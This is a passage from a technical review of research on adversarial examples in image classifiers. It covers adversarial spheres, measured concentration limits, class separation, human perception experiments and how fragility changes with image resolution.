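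To test whether training had simply failed to find the perfect solution, Gilmer and colleagues started a network at that solution. All of its αᵢ were correct, and it gave points on the inner sphere a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer one, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. If the starting ellipsoid was a sphere, these probabilities imply a radius of about 1.15, almost exactly that of the ideal boundary.

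Training moved the network away from this solution. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again, and the number of incorrect axes kept rising. The average loss on test points fell throughout, while the loss on the worst point rose sharply. This happened because the training loss doesn't measure accuracy directly and still falls when the network becomes more confident about points it already classifies correctly. Training can therefore slightly improve the loss on typical points while making it much worse on very rare ones.

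### Why other models succeed or fail

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, simplified the model further by using logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, which also gives an ellipsoidal boundary but can't rotate it. With a large training set, the model had no adversarial inputs. With 1,000 training points, it still classified all 100,000 validation points correctly, but the attack found points that the model misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Penalizing large weights didn't help. They point out that the penalty is a poor fit for this problem because the classes don't overlap and the ideal classifier has large weights.

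Averaging over many models that fit the training data did help. With 1,000 points, many different ellipsoids separate the two classes, and they tend to classify points far from the data differently. Bekasov and Murray sampled these models with a standard Bayesian method and averaged their predictions. The averaged model could still be wrong, but no longer confidently, as the highest probability that an attack could get for the wrong class fell from 0.999 to 0.558. The average probability of the right class on ordinary points fell only from 1.000 to 0.976.

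Their best result came from building in the assumption that the model's weights were likely to be close to a shared value, as they are for a sphere. The attack then raised the probability of the wrong class to at most 0.341, so it found no misclassified point, and confidence on ordinary points returned to 1.000. This assumption required some knowledge of the answer, which is harder to get for photographs.

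ReLU networks have particular difficulty with this task. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a very wide ReLU network on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the error rate on new points fell steadily. They then moved every training point straight inward or outward onto the other sphere, a distance of only 0.1. The network misclassified all of these moved points, even with around 60,000 of them. As a group, the moved points have the same distribution as ordinary data, so the network misclassifies them only because their positions depend on its training set.

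Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the network's biases, the constants it adds at each layer. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by 1.1 also multiplies its output by 1.1. The output's sign stays the same, so the network gives the same label to any two points in the same direction from the origin. It can still classify most random points correctly if it has learned suitable responses in different directions, but it can't use a point's distance from the origin, which determines the correct label.

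They analysed infinitely wide networks whose only bias is at the output, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.11. After training, the output is +1 at each inner training point and −1 at each outer one. Moving an inner point onto the outer sphere changes its output to 1.11 − 0.11s, where s depends on the size of the bias and the training set but not on the point. The network classifies the moved point correctly only if s is greater than about 10.1. For outer points moved inward, the threshold is about 9.1. As s increases, accuracy on the moved points should therefore rise from 0 to 100% in two jumps.

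Bachmann and colleagues found in their 100-dimensional experiments that either more training data or a larger initial output bias alone removed all the errors on moved points. The larger bias also worked in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They conclude that the failure comes from combining a dataset in which only length matters with networks that respond mostly to direction, and that it is not evidence of a general defect in neural networks.

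That conclusion seems right for the moved points, but it doesn't settle the original question. The test checks one chosen point near each training point, while a gradient search can move in any direction along the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network also had batch normalisation in its hidden layers. Batch normalisation usually adds learned constants that act much like biases, so missing biases may not explain the network's errors.

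### Methods with a robustness guarantee

In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note that the rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 withstands every change shorter than 0.15. This is the best possible on these spheres, because the gap between them is 0.3. They then ask how much robustness one can guarantee from any accurate classifier without knowing the rule.

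Their method divides the space at random into cells less than 0.3 across, so no cell contains points from both spheres. It labels each cell by a majority vote of the original classifier's answers on the data in that cell. A cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of its data, so the error rate at most doubles. An attacker can succeed on a correctly labelled point only by moving it into another cell, which is impossible if the point is far enough from the cell's edge.

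In high dimensions, most points in a cell are near its edge, so the largest change the guarantee covers shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the distance formula. If at most 10% of points may be vulnerable in 500 dimensions, the guarantee covers changes of the order of 0.0002, ignoring a constant factor. The classifier could be more robust than this in practice, but the proof guarantees far less robustness than the simple length rule achieves. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that their guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original classifier's error rate is much lower than the share of points that may be vulnerable, as it is for the very accurate networks in these experiments.

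*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses high-dimensional geometry to defend against adversarial inputs. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. The method links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, so the inner points form one densely connected group and the outer points have no links. A new point joins the group if it is on the inner sphere and stays isolated if it is on the outer one, even if the point is changed slightly. The method turns these links into numerical features that a simple classifier can use to tell which sphere a point is on.

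They prove that this works for changes up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres (0.0375 here), for all but a share of points that shrinks exponentially as n grows. In 500 dimensions, though, the distance between two inner points still varies by about 0.03 either way, nearly as much as the allowed change. Some inner points will therefore lack some of their expected links, and the guarantee becomes strong only in higher dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the same data because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

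## Whether real images meet the theorems' conditions

For the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the inputs and could calculate how far away the errors had to be. For photographs, researchers have only samples, which they have used to estimate how fast sets of images grow when expanded, how far apart the classes are, and how much volume each class occupies. Researchers can also check theorems about every classifier against human vision.

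### Measuring concentration from samples

Suppose a classifier gets a share α of images wrong. Under the error-set definition, an attacker with budget ε succeeds on every image within ε of one of these errors, so the classifier's robust accuracy is one minus the probability of the error set's ε-expansion. The most robust classifier with that error rate has the error set that grows least when expanded. Its robust accuracy is the limit that concentration imposes, which is at most 1 − α because expanding a set never makes it smaller.

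Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this limit for standard image datasets. They used the images in each dataset to stand in for the unknown distribution, and searched only among simple shapes because they couldn't check every possible error set. For ℓ∞ changes, each candidate error set was everything outside a union of T boxes; for ℓ2 changes, it was a union of T balls. They proved that the best value found within these families approaches the true one as T and the number of images increase, provided there are at least T⁴ images.

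The shapes have to be simple because a very flexible set can fit around the sampled images and then expand over many new ones. The team saw this when they tried sets defined by a neural network.

Their ℓ∞ search finds images with many close neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It puts the errors outside the boxes, because an error set near a crowded region would cover many images as soon as it expanded. They drew the boxes using training images and measured the growth on separate test images. But they also used the test images to choose the number of boxes, which may make the measured growth slightly too small.

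For CIFAR-10, with an error rate of about 5% and a budget of 8/255, the best set they found expanded to cover 18% of test images. Any limit that concentration sets on robust accuracy is therefore 82% or higher. For MNIST, with an error rate of about 1% and a budget of 0.3, the expanded set covered 7%.

They also compared these limits with adversarially trained networks from 2018. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 53% of images, while an error set with a similar starting size expanded to only 29%. On MNIST, the figures were 10.7% and 8.3%, so the network seemed to be almost as robust as concentration allowed.

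### Better limits from half-spaces

The MNIST result turned out to come from a weak search. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces and found error sets that grow much less. The paper proves a lower bound on how fast sets grow under any Gaussian distribution, including those with correlated coordinates, and half-spaces meet this bound exactly in some cases.

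An ℓ∞ change of size ε moves the score w·x by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A slow-growing half-space therefore needs a direction w in which the images vary a lot but the sum of the absolute weights is small. The algorithm finds the directions in which the data vary most, tries several modified versions of each, and places the boundary so that the required share of images lies beyond it. It then keeps the half-space that grows least.

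Average brightness shows why photographs can have such directions. For random points of the cube, the average value varies so little that an attacker who shifts every value by 0.031 moves the average by six standard deviations. In photographs, pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so average brightness varies more. If it were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same attack would move it by only a third of a standard deviation, and a set containing the darkest 5% of images would grow to about 9%.

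Prescott and colleagues first tested the method on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, where the right answer is known. A set with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95% when each coordinate may move by one standard deviation. The half-space method gave 26.4%, while the earlier method gave 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, a half-space with 5.2% of the images grew to 6.3%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, a half-space with 1.25% of the images grew to 1.75%, so the network that had looked nearly optimal was far below the limit on robustness.

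Each measured limit comes from one set, and another set may grow less. The true limit is therefore at least as high as the measured one, apart from a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points for half-spaces on CIFAR-10. With a 5% error rate, the limit also can't exceed 95%, so for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it lies between about 93.7% and 95%. Classifiers with fewer errors face no stricter limit, because the minimum size after expansion is no greater for a smaller error set than for a larger one.

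The theoretical guarantee of getting within δ of the best half-space requires a number of images proportional to n·log(n)/δ². For n = 3,072 and an error of one percentage point, that is about 250 million times an unspecified constant, far more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. But the guarantee is only needed to rule out a much better half-space, and the range from 93.7% to 95% leaves little room for one.

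A sample can't show that anyone could train a classifier that reaches the limit. The 93.7% figure comes from a classifier that is correct everywhere except in one half-space, and constructing it requires knowing all the true labels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only small images, so these measurements don't show how concentration changes with resolution.

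### Errors on ambiguous images

The slowest-growing error set may be one that no sensible classifier would have. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The set that grows least lies on the far side of one cluster, as far as possible from the other class, so a classifier with this error set would misclassify the easiest inputs while getting the hardest ones right.

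They therefore restrict the search to error sets that contain enough ambiguous images. They measure ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If an image's official label is "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 25% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.55. The score ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The average over all test images is below 0.1. For the images that leading adversarially trained models got wrong, the average is between 0.17 and 0.23, so these models tend to fail on images that people also find unclear.

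Zhang and Evans required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 in the error set and searched among unions of ℓ∞ boxes. For perturbations of 8/255 and an error rate of 5%, the limit was about 91%, compared with 92.4% when the same search ignored labels. At an error rate of 8%, the limits were about 82% and 90%, respectively. Few datasets have this many human labels per image, and Zhang and Evans report limits only for CIFAR-10.

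The table gives the highest robust accuracy compatible with the data, according to each method. The error rate is about 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces | Zhang and Evans, label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.4% | 98.7% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% | – |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 90.1% | 98.0% | – |
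| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.9% | 94.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.3% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

The label-uncertainty limits are less certain than the half-space ones. They come from a heuristic search that used only 5,000 images, so better error sets may exist. The threshold of 0.17 is also based on the mistakes of existing models. A new training method could produce a classifier whose few remaining errors fall on less ambiguous images, and the limit wouldn't apply to it.

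Zhang and Evans also tested whether letting a classifier abstain helps. When an adversarially trained network skipped the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping 2% could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the network had failed under attack on most of the skipped images. But about 40% of the remaining images were still vulnerable.

### How far trained classifiers fall short

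RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a ranking whose top entry is a 2023 network trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The network has 93.27% accuracy on ordinary images and 71.07% under attack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a benchmark-results page, lists 71.1% as its highest score for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Newer networks may have higher scores.

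Attacks therefore lower the 2023 network's accuracy by 22 percentage points. The half-space found by Prescott and colleagues grew by about one point at the same perturbation size, so concentration alone accounts for very little of this loss. Label uncertainty may account for more. The network's error rate is 6.7%, between the two rates for which Zhang and Evans limit robust accuracy to 91% and 82%, so its robust accuracy is roughly 11 to 20 points below those limits. Explaining the rest requires looking at how people build and train networks, or at some property of the task that these limits leave out.

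### When a robust classifier can exist

These measurements test the theorem that starts from a classifier's errors. The cube theorem instead requires an upper bound U_c on the density of each class. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, examine this condition by asking what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists.

They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier keeps the correct label under every ℓ2 change of up to ε, for all but a share δ of inputs. Their first theorem says that at least one class must then be localized, which means that a set with at least 1 − δ of the class's probability has a volume of at most

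C·exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. If the classes are equally common, all K of them must be localized, though the share allowed outside the small set rises to Kδ. (Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

The proof concerns the region where the classifier gives a certain label. An input in this region is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it has the same label, so the union of these balls around all the safe points also fits inside the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum volume for this union. Since the region fits in a ball of radius 1, the safe points can fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, which is less than exp(−nε).

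For example, a ball of radius 30 can hold all 32 by 32 colour images. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes ε = 0.017 after scaling, and the safe points for any label fill less than 10⁻²² of the region with that label. A classifier can be robust only if nearly all the real images of some class fall within that fraction of the region.

This condition is easy to meet in high dimensions, though it sounds severe. A class spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.98 fills about 10⁻²⁷ of the volume of the ball of radius 1, even though it reaches nearly as far in every direction. Localization also doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could share the same small region.

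The second theorem therefore adds a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a set containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under changes of up to ε. In the simplest case, the sets are all more than 2ε apart, and the classifier gives label k to every point within ε of the k-th set. This construction depends only on the separation, and the small volumes then follow from the first theorem.

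Pal and colleagues give an example of such data on the sphere. Every point of class 1 lies within 0.1 of the north pole, and its distance from the pole is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper bound at the pole, so the theorem about the sphere guarantees nothing. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes, and an attacker who can move points by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across it. In high dimensions, almost all of class 2 is near the equator, too far from the boundary to be pushed across.

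These theorems are consistent with the earlier ones, which assume that the data are spread out enough. But they don't provide a way to find the robust classifier, which could still be too hard to compute or impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples.

### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance.

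| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Budget used in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack budget, so an attacker can't turn two images from different classes into the same image. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 8.

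Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so a change smaller than r can't make another class the closest. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 give an r of 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed in adversarial attacks.

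Applying the theorem requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but a dataset contains only some of those images. Adding more images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, so two possible photographs from different classes may be much closer than any pair in CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that perfect robustness is possible on the full distribution, but they argue that such close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

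A test image that is far from the wrong class also isn't necessarily close to the right one. If an image of a cat is 0.22 from the nearest training image of a frog and 0.3 from the nearest one of a cat, a rule that assigns the class of the nearest training image will call it a frog. The separation shows that robustness and accuracy don't conflict on these images, but not how to learn a classifier that has both.

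### How much volume image classes occupy

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) tested localization directly, by estimating the volume that each image class occupies at different resolutions. They used the food photographs and AI-generated images from their attack experiments, along with VegSeed, a set of photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary most and least, then drew the smallest box along these directions that holds all the images. They summarise its volume V as

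λ = −ln(V)/n

so V = exp(−λn), and a higher λ means stronger localization. The typical side of the box, measured by the geometric mean, has length exp(−λ). The table gives the average λ over the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated) | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

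For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. λ should increase somewhat with resolution, because neighbouring pixels become more alike and the added dimensions contain little variation. The classes are also small compared with a box around the whole dataset. At 32×32, the whole VegSeed dataset has a λ of 0.43, so an average class fills around 10⁻⁴⁹⁴ of that box. The gap in λ between the classes and the whole dataset widens at higher resolutions.

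The exact values depend heavily on how the team prepared the data. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, which vary in at most 299 directions, so a box around them would have zero volume in 3,072 dimensions. To avoid this, the team made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They say the altered images aren't meant to be a faithful sample of the class. The box's width in many directions may therefore depend more on the choice of alterations than on the variety of real seeds.

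At 96×96, an image has 27,648 values, nearly as many as there are images in a class, so the narrowest directions in the sample look narrower than they are. For independent Gaussian data, a standard formula from random-matrix theory implies that this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96×96 and less than 0.03 at 32×32. That is much less than the rise from 0.80 to 2.91, but the effect may be larger here because the altered copies aren't independent. The box shape creates an error in the other direction, because much of a box contains no images and the class may fill far less than the whole box.

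Even large errors in λ would not rescue the cube theorem. A class in a box of volume exp(−λn) has a U_c of at least exp(λn), so the theorem's guarantee becomes useful only when πε² is about as large as λn, or

ε ≈ √(λn/π)

With λ = 0.8 and n = 3,072, U_c is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 28. Two random points in the cube are typically only 23 apart. A change of length 28, spread evenly, would alter every colour value by half its full range. With the VegSeed value at 96×96, the change would have to alter every colour value by 0.96 of its range, almost a switch from black to white.

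If λ were ten times smaller at 32×32, the theorem would still require an ε of nearly 9, or 0.16 per value. It would give a guarantee at ε = 0.5 only if λ were below about 0.0006 and the typical side of the box spanned more than 99.9% of the range. Photographs are spread far less evenly than that.

The cube theorem therefore can't explain adversarial inputs for these images. The volume estimates also don't show that a robust classifier exists, because localization is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes satisfy the stronger condition, which includes separation.

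### Human vision as a test case

Theorems about every classifier also apply to people, so researchers can test them against human judgments. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as an example of a robust, though imperfect, classifier.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested how small a change to an image can alter what people see. They used 224 by 224 colour photographs from ImageNet with values between 0 and 1, so n = 150,528. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, and the largest possible distance is 388. The researchers estimated that random changes of length up to 30 don't affect human recognition, and asked whether deliberately chosen changes of the same length would.

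Since nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgment, they used neural networks to choose the changes. They ran projected gradient descent on several versions of an image classifier, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training. They showed the altered photographs to 119 people recruited online. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

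Changes designed against the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed against a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 had a large effect. At length 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category, with the change limited to the same length, didn't raise the rate above its baseline. In follow-up tests, showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

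These changes are much larger than those that fool ordinary networks. Spread evenly, a change of length 30 alters each colour value by 0.077, or about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, which people can see. An altered photograph of a dog may contain visible features of a bird. If human judgment defines the correct label, the label has changed in such cases. The altered image then counts as a successful attack under the original-label definition but not under the error-set definition.

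People therefore show the same difference between worst-case and random directions as trained networks do. A random change of length 30 in 150,528 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.08 along any given direction, so the fact that people ignore random changes of this length tells us little about how they would respond to chosen ones.

The experiment also gives a rough comparison between people and adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues tested the same altered images on a second network with the same design and training method but different starting weights. People typically needed changes about twice as long as the second network did to be affected to the same degree. Neither people nor the second network faced an attack designed specifically for them, and both would probably be more vulnerable to one.

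The results are compatible with a theorem that puts a change of label within a distance of 30 for most photographs. A theorem that puts one within a distance of 1 would be much harder to reconcile with everyday experience, since that distance means an average change of less than one brightness level per value. But the experiment can't strictly rule it out. The search relied on networks that only approximate human vision, so 30 is an upper limit on the change needed to affect people, and smaller changes may be enough.

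## How dimension relates to fragility in trained image classifiers

Classes of photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that the cube theorem guarantees nothing about them. Classifiers trained on photographs are still fragile, and dimension might be part of the reason. The most direct test is to change the number of pixels and see whether the networks' fragility changes.

### Enlarged digits

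Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, so n grows from 784 to 3,136, but the image contains no new information. They proved that enlargement only multiplies the best achievable robustness, measured in ℓ2 length, by b. If every possible classifier of the small digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε on some share of images, then every possible classifier of the large digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on at least that share, and the converse also holds.

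Any classifier of large digits can also classify small digits if we enlarge them first. Making an image b times as wide and tall repeats each pixel's change b² times, so a change of length ε becomes one of length bε. Similarly, a classifier of small digits can classify large ones if we first average each b × b block of pixels, which reduces a change of length bε to one of length ε at most. A change that is b times as long over b² times as many pixels has the same mean squared error, so the limit on that error is the same for every b.

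Networks trained in the usual way did much worse than this. A network trained on enlarged digits was far more fragile than one trained on the originals, even when perturbations were measured in ℓ2 length, for which the limit grows with image size. Enlarging the digits did not make them harder to classify robustly, so the extra fragility must come from the network or its training.

Adversarial training made the networks' robustness grow with image size at the same rate as the theorem's limit. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them doubled when the images went from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because networks with only a tenth of the possible robustness at every size would show the same doubling. In the half-space measurements for ℓ∞ changes,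 an adversarially trained MNIST network fell well short of the limit.

As with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the likely cause is the slope left over from the network's random starting weights in directions where the training data never vary. The 56 by 56 digits do not vary in at least 2,352 of their 3,136 dimensions. Adversarial training can remove this slope because the attacks produce training examples that vary in those directions.

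Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found attacks that rely almost entirely on such directions in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They spread the pixels of CIFAR-10 images over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. A network trained on the expanded images was more accurate than one trained on the originals (95.6% against 90.5%), but AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Accuracy returned to 86% when they reset the added pixels of the attacked images to their constant value, which shows that most of the harm came through pixels that never varied during training.

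Resetting the pixels still isn't a good defence, because an attacker who knew about the reset, unlike the one in the experiment, could attack the original pixels alone. The network trained on unexpanded images, which has only those pixels, was 0.01% accurate under AutoAttack. The experiment also can't show that the added pixels made the network more fragile, because accuracy under attack was already near zero without them. Only a test with smaller attack budgets could reveal a difference.

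### Similar dimension, different images

A digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 values, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and both datasets have ten classes. Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classifiers much more fragile, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions can't account for the difference.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" attributes the greater fragility of CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with classifiers of enlarged MNIST digits, to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are often identical, so each class has a very high density in a very small region. CIFAR-10 images are more varied, which lowers the density ceiling U_c and, by the cube theorem, could lower the upper limit on robustness.

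The direction of this argument is reasonable, but the theorem can't support it quantitatively if these classes are as localized as those in the volume estimates. A simpler difference between the datasets is how far apart their classes are. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes was more than three times as large for MNIST as for CIFAR-10, so a digit classifier has more room for its boundary. They measured the original digits, but enlarging the images by repeating pixels doesn't change ℓ∞ distances.

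### Photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, whereas a better camera captures more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, using the same three datasets as in their volume estimates. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures and four methods on each dataset at each resolution. The four methods were ordinary training, adversarial training, compressing every input as a JPEG before classifying it, and passing every input through a denoising network.

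They attacked each network with gradient steps that stopped as soon as the label changed, and recorded the mean squared error needed to make the network misclassify 90% of the test images it had originally classified correctly. This error fell as resolution rose in nearly every case. Between the most robust network at 64 pixels and the most robust one at 400, it fell by a factor of about six for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated images.

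The table converts one set of results into other units. The results are for EfficientNet, a convolutional network, with JPEG compression on the seed photographs. The last row gives the ℓ2 length an attack would have needed if the change per pixel had stayed at its 64-pixel value.

| | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension n | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
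| Mean squared error for 90% success | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.77 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.63 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Typical change per value, in brightness levels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 length | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| ℓ2 length at constant change per pixel | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3.76 |

The typical change per value halved while the total ℓ2 length tripled, so the attack got easier by the first measure and harder by the second. In terms of the earlier linear calculation, the distance to the boundary grew by a factor of 3 while √n grew by a factor of 6.25. This result lies between the case where the distance stays fixed and the case where it grows in proportion to √n.

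All 16 combinations of architecture and defence behaved this way on the food photographs, where the ℓ2 length rose by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8 from 64 to 400 pixels. On the AI-generated images, the ℓ2 length also fell for seven of the 16 combinations, all using MobileNet or ResNet-50. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it dropped from 0.80 to 0.32, so the attack became easier by either measure.

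Some of these changes are so small that saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would mostly round them away, unless the attack concentrated them in a few pixels. For example, a typical change of only 0.06 brightness levels was enough to fool an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on the largest AI-generated images.

The study shows a trend across many networks but doesn't isolate the cause. A 400-pixel photograph has fine texture that its 64-pixel version lacks, so the content of the images changes along with the dimension. The networks may also contribute, since gradients that start at a fixed ℓ2 length make attacks easier as pixels are added. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They think high-dimensional geometry alone may not be a sufficient explanation, because their image classes are so strongly localized.

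One of their four architectures offers a partial control. It is a frozen image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, followed by a small classifier. The encoder always receives images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and its weights are the same in every test, so they can't explain why the mean squared error needed to fool the ordinarily trained version on food photographs fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷. A difference in image detail could still explain the fall.

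### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford and colleagues take a single image and consider all the copies that result from adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. They don't need to know how photographs are distributed, because the distribution of these noisy copies is known exactly. The isoperimetric inequality is sharp for this distribution.

Suppose a network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half. At least half of the copies must then lie within

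σ·Φ⁻¹(1−μ)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is again the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The network can be of any kind. The worst case for an attacker is a flat boundary, for which the median distance is exactly this value.

For example, if σ = 0.1 and the network misclassifies one noisy copy in 1,000, at least half of the copies are within 0.31 (0.1 × 3.09) of an error. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.48.

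As with the earlier linear classifier, the dimension n affects only the length of the noise, which is about 5.5 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 39 for a 224 by 224 one. High dimension therefore explains why the errors are so close compared with the length of the noise, but not why the network fails on any noisy copies at all.

The theorem is also about noisy copies, while most attacks start from a clean image. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, almost all noise vectors have nearly the same length, and only about 1% are longer than 5.7. A network that misclassified exactly the points farther than 5.7 from the clean image would therefore get about 1% of noisy copies wrong, even though the clean image had no error within 5.7. Ford and colleagues assume that the boundary is roughly flat, which lets them use the same formula to predict the clean image's distance to the nearest error.

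They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and multiplied it by 2.33 to get the predicted distance to the nearest error if the boundary were flat. They then compared this with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient search could find. The typical distances were mostly close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed from it the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

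The fit is looser for individual images. For the CIFAR-10 image that the network sometimes classified as a frog, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. (The published error rate of 0.21% implies a distance of 0.114, while a rate of 2.1% implies 0.081, so either one figure is a misprint or the prediction counts errors other than "frog".) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. Both searches targeted the specific wrong label that the noise had produced. When any wrong label was allowed for the panda, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for that one label.

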